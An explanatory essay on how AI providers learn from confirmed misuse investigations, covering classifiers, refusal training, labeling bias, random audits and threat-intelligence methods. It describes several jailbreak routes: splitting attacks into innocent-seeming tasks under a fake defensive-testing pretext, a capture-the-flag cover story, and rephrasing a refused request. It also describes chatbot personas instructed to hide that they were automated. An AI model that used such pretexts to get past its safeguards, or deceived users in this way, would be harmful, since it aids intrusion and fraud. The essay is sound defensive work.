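# Using confirmed AI misuse cases to improve classifiers, refusal training and usage policy

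## What an abuse investigation produces and which safeguards can learn from it

Providers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, forbid uses such as fraud, computer intrusion, weapons development and covert surveillance. When a provider suspects that an account is breaking its rules, its staff can review the activity, work out what the user was trying to achieve, and close the account. A confirmed case is an investigation in which the provider concluded from evidence that an account or group of accounts broke its rules. Many cases concern a campaign, which means all the activity of one actor or group working toward one abusive goal, often across several accounts.

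Confirmed cases are scarce compared with bans. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all reasons, including use from countries where it offers no service. No team could have investigated more than a small fraction of them. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse over the year to March 2026 drew on 832 banned accounts. A provider therefore has only a small set of detailed records of confirmed abuse, each showing how one attacker behaved. These records are hard to turn into protection against other attackers, who will use different accounts and different words.

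### One investigation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The company took all six in response to an espionage campaign it uncovered in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in the middle of that month the company noticed suspicious activity, which it later traced to misuse of Claude Code, its programming tool. Such leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public material. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions comparing an account's activity with typical usage to spot unusual spikes, and monitoring hacker forums. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led to an investigation of a Cambodia-based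 scam network.

The espionage investigation took ten days. Human operators had picked roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had built a framework in which Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators used a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on their own, and told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. An investigator who read only a handful of these requests would probably have seen ordinary security work. Reading the requests in sequence revealed the abuse, but there were thousands of them, often several per second, so the team used Claude to help analyse the data.

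Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The company attempts attribution only where the evidence allows. Although the name of a government isn't useful in a classifier, attribution helps improve safeguards by establishing which accounts belong together. This matters because even ten thousand messages from one group are evidence only about that group's habits.

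During the investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with authorities. It then expanded its detection capabilities and developed better classifiers for malicious activity, though the announcement gives no figures for the improvement. Anthropic published the case on 13 November. A day later, it corrected its claim that the attack had reached thousands of requests per second.

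An abuse investigation leaves the provider with the requests and replies in order, account data such as sign-up details and network addresses, technical indicators such as the domains the attacker used, and the investigators' judgement of the purpose. However, an actor found to be misusing the model may also have sent legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which investigators linked nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. If a classifier were trained to treat everything from the group as weapons development, its training data would mislabel the legitimate requests from those eight accounts.

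### Bans and blocklists

The quickest responses are to ban the account and to add its identifiers to a blocklist, which holds known addresses, domains, payment cards or files that the system automatically rejects. Both can take effect at once, but they recognise only what the provider has already seen and don't improve the system's ability to detect new cases. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated pipelines that register accounts and cycle through them, which makes each ban easy to recover from.

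Blocklists work well when the same item comes back unchanged. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. Written requests are rarely repeated word for word, so exact matching is of little use against most misuse of a language model.

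### Three places where a lesson can last

Anything more general has to go into a misuse classifier, into the assistant's own training, or into the written rules.

A misuse classifier is a model separate from the assistant that scores requests, replies or whole exchanges for prohibited use. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude that checks for one kind of harm during the conversation. The provider decides separately how to respond to a high score. It can send the exchange to a human reviewer, stop the reply, or add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that a model reads before the conversation) so that the assistant answers more carefully. The harm an error does depends on this choice. A false alarm sent to a reviewer wastes some staff time, while one that stops the reply denies a legitimate user an answer. Users do not see the classifier and often do not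 see its effects either.

Updating a classifier is usually the fastest way to apply what an investigation found, because a provider can replace it without changing the assistant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that after a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, the company built a classifier for that kind of activity and added a new detection method. Retraining still takes labelled examples and time. OpenAI has reduced the delay with a classifier that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it, so staff can change its behaviour by editing the text. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of the tool, notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and that reasoning through a policy can take a lot of time and computing power.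 A single confirmed case may not provide enough variety to train such a classifier, because although it may well contain thousands of messages, they all come from the same source.

Refusal training teaches the assistant itself to decline, limit or redirect harmful requests. It is slower because the changes reach users only with a newly trained version of the model. Safeguards staff at Anthropic can work with the training teams to update the reward models, which score the assistant's answers during training, and can change the system prompt as a stopgap until the new version is ready. Another drawback is that attackers can see a refusal and try again.

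A case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) shows both the use and the risk of refusal training. An actor linked to China asked Gemini, Google's model, to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini declined to give details. The actor then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition for practice, and got useful answers. Many of the actor's later requests opened with the same story. Google says it has since strengthened both its classifiers and the model. It also points out that the same questions from a real competitor would be harmless. A model trained to refuse whenever a user mentions capture-the-flag would turn away students and security professionals in every product built on it. Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, may last until the model's next version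 if it comes from training.

The usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with the provider's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk to individuals, and guidelines for particular settings such as products for minors. Staff can draft a new rule in an afternoon, but customers then need time to learn of it and adjust their products, and the provider has to update its classifiers and training to match. The policy is public, so attackers can read it too. Errors in it spread further than errors in other safeguards, because investigators cite it to justify bans and the people who label training examples take their definitions from it. A rule that is too broad puts honest customers in breach, and a gap leaves staff with no rule to cite against an obvious harm.

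One case can inform more than one of these safeguards. Anthropic describes three linked surveillance operations by Chinese security organs. In one, Claude refused a request but complied when the actor asked again in another form. In another, it complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic is using these findings in new safeguards and in model training.

### Overfitting

The main danger in learning from a few cases is overfitting, which happens when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Suppose a provider bans a romance scammer who tells every target that "the stars owe me one honest person", then trains a filter on his 2,000 messages. Hardly any legitimate message contains this sentence, so the filter can sort its training data almost perfectly by looking only for it. The next scammer writes about golf and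 then about a frozen bank account, and the filter misses her. It also wrongly blocks a novelist who has read about the case and given the line to a fictional swindler.

The stock phrase is a surface feature, meaning a property of the text, such as a phrase, format or language, that can change while the harmful purpose stays the same. The novelist's request is a benign neighbour, a legitimate request that resembles an abusive one in topic or form but differs in purpose or in what it asks for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) finds that many scams start with a cold contact, then appeal to strong emotion, then demand money. A lesson closer to this pattern would be better, because the wording around it varies widely. One network replied to social media posts about golf by American men in the medical professions. Another advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian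 men interested in yachts and fine dining, and a third posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. A filter that learned the pattern might catch the next scammer, but it would still struggle to distinguish a real scam from one a novelist had written out in full.

### Measuring errors

Every decision of such a filter falls into one of four cells.

| | Filter flags the message | Filter lets it pass |
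|---|---|---|
| **Abusive message** | Scam caught | Scam missed |
| **Legitimate message** | Novelist blocked | Novelist left alone |

Recall is the share of abusive items that a safeguard catches, so it depends only on the upper row. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a safeguard wrongly flags, so it depends only on the lower row. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, so it depends on the two cells under "flags". The base rate is the share of all traffic, or of all accounts, that is abusive. It strongly affects precision because when abuse is rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags fall on innocent people.

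Providers see some of these cells much better than others. Missed abuse stays hidden until something else exposes it. Wrongful bans come to light partly through appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. In the preceding half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty. The increase could reflect more mistaken bans, more generous review, or both, and the figures leave out anyone who was wrongly banned and never appealed.

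All these measures describe a safeguard's performance only on the data used to calculate them. The romance filter has excellent recall on the first scammer's messages and almost none on the second's. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a safeguard was trained on and the data it is used on. Shift can come from harmless changes, such as a new product or a new group of users, or from adversarial adaptation, in which attackers change their behaviour in response to a safeguard. When a safeguard is trained on confirmed cases, some shift is likely from the first day because investigators do not pick cases at random.

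### Spam, payment fraud and malware

Email companies, banks and antivirus firms have worked on similar problems for decades, and much of what they learned applies to AI misuse. Fraudulent payments are rare, as are abusive accounts, though spam makes up a large part of all email. Labels arrive late, since a cardholder may notice a false charge only weeks after the payment. In all three fields attackers adapt, so a filter that worked in spring may fail by autumn.

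A card payment has an amount, a merchant, a time and a place, but a request to an AI assistant can be about anything, in any language, and a user can spread it over many sessions. Many requests are also dual-use, meaning they serve harmful and legitimate purposes equally well, and the text may not show which purpose applies. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that had used more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were meeting human beings. The operator's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charging scheme. The last difference helps the AI provider. An email company can filter a scam letter but doesn't write it, while an AI provider also runs the system that writes the letter and can train it to decline.

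## Checking what the confirmed cases represent and what they miss

Before an account becomes a confirmed case, something has to draw attention to it, usually an existing detector. An investigator then has to think it worth days of work, and the evidence has to support a conclusion. Each step favours some kinds of abuse over others, so confirmed cases reflect the provider's detectors and priorities as well as the abuse itself.

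Detectors catch blatant abuse most easily. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a likely sign of an unsophisticated actor, because skilled ones ask for help in ways that look beneficial. Investigators, meanwhile, favour unusual cases. Anthropic writes that the cases it published in September 2026 "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity. Confirmed cases therefore tend to miss competent people whose harmful work looks routine. One actor in the same publication, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude draft quote requests and tender documents that concealed the likely buyers, Russian government and defence customers. Each request seemed mundane on its own. Anthropic caught this actor, but there are presumably similar cases that no one has documented.

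### The selective-labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes data in which a human decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Testing a prediction tool on released defendants therefore means testing it on people the judges already considered safe.

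A detector can skew the confirmed cases by sending some kinds of abuse to review more often than others. Suppose 1,000 accounts are abusive, and half of them openly mention hacking tools. The detector flags 200 of the accounts that mention the tools and 10 of those that don't. If reviewers confirm all 210, about 95 percent of the confirmed accounts mention hacking tools, compared with 50 percent of all abusive accounts. More investigations of the same kind won't correct this, because the detector will still select accounts in the same way.

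Accounts that nobody reviewed have no label. Nearly all of them are legitimate, but if they are all labeled that way, the abuse that the current classifier misses enters the training data as harmless, and the next classifier learns to miss it too. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

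Blocking also distorts the data. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes this effect in fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. Once a model blocks most fraud of one type, the next training set contains little of it, and the new model is skewed toward whatever the old one let through. Misuse records can shift in the same way. Anthropic found a researcher who had spent weeks planning experiments on adapting avian influenza to mammals, using only the company's weakest models because its classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. The record therefore shows what a person asks of a weak model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which repeated retraining on selectively labelled data leads to a model arbitrarily far from the one full labels would have produced.

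Late labels are a milder problem, at least in principle. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), performance estimates are out of date but not biased if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. If either does, the estimates become biased. This usually happens in misuse work because subtle abuse takes longer to confirm than blatant abuse, so the newest confirmed cases are likely to be the easy ones.

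### Fast and slow labels in payment fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) draws on work with an industrial partner to model how a fraud team gets its labels. Each day a classifier ranks the authorised payments by risk. Investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards, up to 100 cards a day in the main experiments, and label the recent payments on each. These labels arrive quickly, but they cover only a small share of payments, all on cards the classifier had already ranked as high risk. The other payments are labelled later, when a cardholder disputes the charge or when enough time has passed without a complaint that the bank treats the payment as genuine. The experiments assume a delay of one week for these labels, and 15 days in a second round.

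Rather than pool all the labels to train one model, the researchers trained one on 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. Both were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained each tree on all the frauds in its model's training data and a small random sample of genuine payments, so that the genuine payments wouldn't vastly outnumber the frauds. The data covered more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent. The table gives the average share of alerted payments that turned out to be fraud.

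| Training labels | 2013 data | 2014–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 50% | 57% |
| Both kinds, pooled in one model | 54% | 61% |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 73% |
| Both kinds, two models averaged | 75% | 77% |

Pooling does badly because the many old labels outweigh the few fresh ones. The investigators' labels do nearly as well alone as in combination, but they do worse on a different measure. Given one random fraud and one random genuine payment from the later data, the model trained only on investigators' labels gave the fraud the higher score 87 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the averaged models and 96 percent for an idealised model with a prompt label for every payment. The model trained only on investigators' labels had learned to separate fraud from payments that merely look suspicious, and had seen few ordinary payments. A misuse classifier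 trained only on investigated accounts would probably have the same trouble with ordinary traffic.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried importance weighting, the standard correction for a biased sample, which gives more weight to training examples that had a low chance of selection. It made the investigators' model worse, with the share of fraud in its alerts falling from 73 to 68 percent in the later data and to 59 percent in the earlier. The payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be fraud, so the correction reduces the influence of the most useful examples. The correction did work when the researchers deliberately created a different bias by drawing labels at random from payments above 500 euros. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels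 even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes using decisions on which experts consistently agree. For instance, a provider might count a type of account as legitimate if every investigator who sees one clears it.

One half of the payment design doesn't carry over to AI misuse. Cardholders read their statements, so a month without a complaint is fair evidence that a payment was genuine. Nobody checks an AI provider's traffic this way. The people who exchanged messages with the dating-app personas didn't know that an AI was writing to them or which company provided it. Slow labels for misuse come from later investigations, police requests and other companies, and may never arrive.

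Labels that arrive late can make a good detector look bad at first. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check on 20 accounts that a new method had flagged. The platform had deactivated all 20, but it recorded many of the bans only under later fraud cases. Anyone comparing the flags with the list of known fraudsters at the time would have counted those accounts as false alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label a blind period, and notes that fraudsters exploit it by changing their methods before the labels arrive.

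The opposite mistake is to trust a model because it scores well against past decisions. In a simulated task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to find the order thieves among 308 couriers. The agent used past deactivations and confirmed theft cases as labels, and its model scored 0.93 out of 1 against those labels on later data. But the history was reliable in only one direction, so the score mostly measured agreement with earlier enforcement. The task's instructions had recommended using that history, as a manager implicitly does by handing over past bans as training data.

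### Random audits of unflagged traffic

The direct remedy is to review some accounts that no detector picked. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) uses simulations of insurance fraud to show why even a little randomness helps. Each simulated claim has two characteristics that raise the chance of fraud equally. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim keeps choosing claims where both characteristics are at their maximum. After 1,000 investigations it knows their combined effect but cannot tell how much each contributes, and its estimates settle on wrong values. When the insurer instead drew claims at random, in proportion to their predicted fraud probability, it recovered the right values. The conditions under which this holds in general are only conjectured. Misuse investigators would face the same problem if every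 account they reviewed both hid its location and asked about malware, because reviewing more such accounts would not show which of the two matters.

An audit also gives an estimate of how much abuse the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier leaves 20 million conversations unflagged in a month. Staff draw 10,000 of them at random and find 4 that are abusive. That is a rate of 0.04 percent, or about 8,000 missed conversations in the month. Four is a small number, however. A 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of finds runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which puts the missed total anywhere between 2,200 and 20,500. If the classifier correctly flagged 6,000 abusive conversations in the same month, its estimated recall is

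6,000 / (6,000 + 8,000) = 43 percent,

with a plausible range from 23 to 73 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many reviews. Finding nothing would not have meant that there was nothing to find, because zero finds in 10,000 are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 6,000 missed conversations.

Platforms find more violations with a limited number of labels by sampling risky items more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. The system is more likely to sample items with higher risk scores, and it divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of being sampled so that the heavier sampling doesn't distort the total. For the same number of labels,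 the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one weighted only by how often people saw each item.

The method helps most where the risk score is already informative. Suppose the provider in the example draws 5,000 of its reviews from the million conversations with the highest scores below the flagging threshold, and 5,000 from the other 19 million. It finds 15 abusive conversations in the first sample, so it estimates that the first group contains 3,000, with an interval from 1,700 to 4,900. It finds none in the second sample, but the second group could still contain as many as 11,400. The provider therefore learns much more about abuse that resembles known abuse than about other abuse.

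Even a low rate of reviewer error can account for many of the finds. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of items break a rule and the reviewer wrongly marks 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, about half of the finds are false. In the example above, one mistake per 2,500 innocent conversations would be enough to produce all four finds. A second person should check every find before anyone multiplies the count by 2,000.

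Even a careful reader will miss some abuse when auditing single conversations. Such an audit would have passed the whole dating-app network, because no single exchange revealed the fraud. To find harms of this kind, the provider has to sample accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and look at weeks of activity. Each review then takes much more work and involves reading more of what innocent people wrote. A model can screen the activity first so that staff open only what it flags, but the audit will then miss any abuse the model fails to flag.

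Audits and investigations need the same staff. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. An audit therefore needs its own budget, and it has to continue because old results go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee the current error rate without assuming a limit on how fast fraud changes. Without that assumption, the same evidence is consistent with all of today's automatic decisions being right or all of them being wrong. Deng's procedure automates a decision only where recent random audits support it and leaves the rest to staff. In tests on three public datasets with simulated audits, and with no allowance for change over time, it automated between 67 and 84 percent of decisions. Too few audits delayed automation,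 and too many used up the staff time that automation was meant to save.

### Tips, red teams and sweeps

Outside tips are valuable because they don't depend on the provider's own classifier, and they can be used to roughly estimate its recall. If partners report 50 accounts that prove abusive and the classifier had already flagged 20 of them, its recall on that sort of abuse is around 40 percent. But tips are also a biased sample, since they come from people who noticed a harm and could connect it to the provider. At Pinterest, measured violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users do not report content they went looking for. AI assistants are likely to have the same problem, because the person who sees a harmful answer is usually the one who asked for it.

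Red teams, the testers a provider asks to attack its own system, can find weaknesses that no real attacker has used yet. But their findings don't show how common an attack is, and testers may write differently from criminals. A provider should label these examples as red-team findings so that nobody later uses them to estimate how often attacks happen.

Investigators can also start from a group of users instead of a classifier's flags. Anthropic, for example, reviewed a month of use linked to institutions of adversarial states and counted about 35 separate research projects. Most were routine civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. A file of confirmed misuse would leave out the ordinary projects, which are useful as benign examples from the same institutions. The review doesn't show how common misuse is among other users.

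### Letting some blocked requests through

An audit of unflagged traffic does not show how often the classifier is right when it blocks. To measure this, Stripe released a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waited to see which ones the cardholders disputed. Manapat gives an example with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent, and precision is 80 percent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold and went through, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 percent. When the company trains its next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20.

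A refined version releases more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Each payment's weight is then one divided by its chance of release. In effect, the company sets a monthly budget for the fraud it is willing to allow.

Random release is reasonable for payments because the loss from a fraudulent one is limited to a known amount, which the company can reimburse. The harm from an answer that helps someone make a virus more transmissible has no such limit. The provider cannot take the answer back, and the people at risk never agreed to the experiment. The same goes for sexual material involving children or help with an intrusion in progress. Random release might be tolerable for minor breaches such as spammy advertising copy.

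For severe harms, the provider can block every flagged request and have staff review a random sample of the blocks. This lets the provider estimate precision without giving anyone a dangerous answer. Staff can often judge a request from its text and the account's history, whereas a bank can tell little from a payment until the cardholder complains. But reviewers can't see what the user would have asked next, which sometimes distinguishes vaccine research from misuse.

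Another substitute is to infer the outcomes of blocked items from similar items that went through. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests this on payments, using those at a lower risk level as stand-ins for blocked ones. Rules built on the inferred outcomes raised recall by 12.3 percentage points over a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points for rules built on the true outcomes. The similar gains support using such estimates to choose a general rule, but they don't show whether a particular blocked payment was fraudulent, so a provider shouldn't use the estimates to label individual users.

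### Doubtful labels

Some accounts remain uncertain even after a full investigation. Anthropic's September 2026 publication includes five cases of biological research with military or state connections or covert access to Claude, and the company doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can serve vaccine development, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Another applicant wanted to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The applicant planned to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge would help someone strengthen one. A third researcher was redesigning toxins, apparently for largely therapeutic purposes, but told Claude to describe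 them vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme.

Anthropic closed the accounts of the toxin researcher and of another researcher who was compiling an atlas of venoms because they used Claude from countries where the company offers no service, so the bans don't show that either was doing weapons work. If a training set labeled every ban in the biology file as weapons work, the classifier would learn to treat research on painkillers from venom as an attack. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared, so a label on that account would also apply to all of them.

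It is safer to record separately which rule the user broke, what they requested, what purpose the investigators inferred, and how confident the investigators are in that inference. The chikungunya application would then count as a confirmed example of restricted content, with the user's intent marked as unresolved. Cases with unresolved intent should not be used as either malicious or legitimate examples when training a classifier to recognise malicious purpose. They are still worth keeping because they show where the text alone isn't enough for a decision. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose legitimacy it can verify.

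Reviewers also disagree about easier material. If two reviewers give different labels to 15 percent of items, no classifier can match both of them on more than 85 percent. Dobi and colleagues found that even a majority vote of three people differed measurably from a single person's review. Pinterest's policy experts investigate when widely seen items keep turning up as violations. Some of these items expose an ambiguity in the rule, some are a new kind of threat, and some are labeling mistakes. Averaging the reviewers' votes would have hidden these differences, which matter because correcting the label is enough only for the mistakes.

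Labels from users are noisier still. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested spam filters that were nearly perfect when every training label was correct. Real users make mistakes, contradict one another and sometimes mislabel mail on purpose, and such feedback harmed the filters and in some cases broke them. They found modifications that worked when errors were uniformly random, but natural human errors remained difficult. A likely reason is that people's errors cluster. Many subscribers will report the same newsletter because they have forgotten signing up for it, and more reports then reinforce the mistake. An AI provider that trains on complaints can expect similar clusters of errors around content that is offensive but within the rules.

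### What the provider may keep and train on

Training data can miss abuse that takes a long time to surface, however serious it was, because a label is of little use once the conversation it describes has been deleted. If a provider deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and a tip arrives in the fourth month, investigators may have only account details. Storing conversations longer would help, but the provider would also keep more of what innocent users wrote.

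Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their requests and replies. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used such a service to hide its content. The case was discovered when a classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application. The platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. After the bans, its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Later audits cannot sample traffic that was never stored, so a provider should state that its estimates of missed abuse cover only stored traffic. A classifier can still score unstored requests as they pass, and the provider could keep a count of its flags if the contract allows. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require at least some retention.

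A provider may have permission to read a conversation but not to train on it. A customer's contract may allow staff to investigate suspected abuse but rule out training, and European data protection law ties the use of personal data to specified purposes. Staff should record what the provider may do with each case before anyone copies it into a dataset. People whose conversations came up in a random audit did nothing to attract attention, and a provider can reasonably promise them that it will use their text only for measurement.

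Case files also contain information about victims. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's publication took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, so staff need to replace victims' details with invented ones before using a case file for training.

In the most dangerous cases, the details themselves could help someone cause harm. Anthropic's published cases name the chikungunya virus but leave out the research techniques and the identity of some other agents. A provider can similarly describe the type of request in its training files and remove the working method. A classifier trained on such descriptions may recognise real requests less reliably, so there is reason to keep the originals for testing, under tight access. Providers usually can't keep sexual images of children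 even for testing, because possession is a crime in most countries. They report the images and rely on digital fingerprints instead.

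## Deciding what a case teaches and which safeguard should learn it

Once investigators know how a case was discovered and how far to trust it, they have to decide which parts of it apply to other users. The dating-app network could lead to a block on the operator's web domains, a filter for the operator's instructions to the model, a detector for the way the personas kept people talking, or a rule about charging people to chat with a machine without telling them it is one. These safeguards would differ in which future misusers they caught and which innocent users they inconvenienced.

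### Four levels of description

Investigators can describe the same activity at four levels. Identifiers are the accounts, network addresses, payment cards and domains involved. Wording and format are the phrases, templates and languages in the requests. The method is the sequence of steps that leads to the harm. The harmful purpose is the outcome the actor wanted and who it would harm.

Anthropic published enough about the dating apps to fill in all four. The identifiers include the domain of a marketing site and the address of a US proxy server. The wording was that of an ordinary companion service. The method relied on personas that were instructed never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Paid human workers took the video calls, and users bought coins to keep messaging. The purpose was to charge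 people for a romance with someone who didn't exist.

An investigator writes one sentence for each level, starting with the identifiers, and attaches the transcripts that support it. The sentence about the method should make sense to someone who has never read the transcripts. If it needs a quotation from them, it probably still describes the wording rather than the method. The investigator then asks what another actor with the same aim would have to change to stop fitting the description, and searches a sample of ordinary traffic for legitimate users who fit it.

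### The pyramid of pain

David Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, ranked the clues that network defenders use by how much trouble blocking each one causes an attacker. File hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, rank lowest. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is nearly always right, but changing a single bit of the file produces a new hash. IP addresses are almost as easy to replace. A new domain name costs a little money and may take a day or two to work everywhere.

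Traces left by the attacker's software, such as a misplaced space in the browser name it sends to websites, rank higher. An attacker who loses access because of such a trace has to work out what gave the software away and fix it. If defenders get good enough at recognising a whole tool, the attacker has to find or build another and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's way of working, are at the top. An attacker who can no longer use them has to learn new ones or give up.

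Identifiers in a misuse case correspond to the bottom of the pyramid, wording to the software traces, and method to the top. The pyramid has no level for purpose. Intruders aren't allowed on a company's network, so a defender who recognises an intrusion can usually act without asking what it was for. But people are allowed to use an AI assistant, and they may take the same steps for a crime or for a training course.

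Attackers keep using the same methods because they have few to choose from. *TTP-Based Hunting* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, argues that technology such as Windows limits which techniques will work, so attackers must reuse known ones or put a lot of resources into inventing new ones. People and payment systems impose similar limits on fraud. A romance scammer has to reach a stranger, win their trust and get them to send money, and changing the wording doesn't remove any of those steps.

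The lower levels have become easier for attackers to change since 2013. Bianco considered losing a tool a serious setback for an attacker, but the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 publication had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. A language model can reword a scam script in seconds, so a filter that depends on wording may go out of date even faster.

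The drawback of the upper levels is that they also match more legitimate activity. To limit false alarms, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) suggest in *Summiting the Pyramid* that defenders look for signs that appear however an attacker carries out a technique, choose the ones most specific to malicious use, and then exclude legitimate activity. One of their examples is the scheduled task in Windows, which attackers use to keep malware running and administrators use for routine maintenance. The exclusions should rely on details that are hard for attackers to change, because otherwise attackers can change their behavior to qualify. For example, a scammer could easily exploit an exemption for anyone who claims to be writing a novel. An exemption for a fraud-training company whose identity the provider has checked is harder to exploit.

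Even a precise identifier can be unsuitable for blocking. In *On the Misuse of Indicators*, Bianco separates clues to who is behind an attack from clues that an attack is happening. If one group often plants malware on a popular grammar website, finding the site's address in a confirmed attack points to that group, but an alert on every visit would produce constant false alarms in an office full of technical writers. Anthropic saw two of the Chinese surveillance operations use the same exit point of a commercial VPN. That helps connect the operations, but other customers of the VPN presumably use it too. A case record should therefore mark whether each identifier is suitable for blocking or only for linking accounts.

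### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) described a year of Anthropic's cyber cases mainly at the level of method. They chose 832 banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques involved, so the sample is not representative even of the bans. For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. This gave 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are immediate aims such as getting into a network or stealing data.

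Each actor also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the threat, including clear intent, technical skill and attempts to evade detection. Another 35 reflected how far the model could enable the requested harm and how easily the interface allowed automation. The last 30 were for actual or potential impact, based on classifier scores and investigators' assessments. Guru and colleagues add the three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. With multiplication, an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working computer worm would score close to zero because the intent would be close to zero.

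Most actors used Claude to prepare for attacks. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts, and this kind of preparation was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk actors. The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some techniques, including stealing stored passwords and installing hidden control pages on web servers, were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group as in the whole sample.

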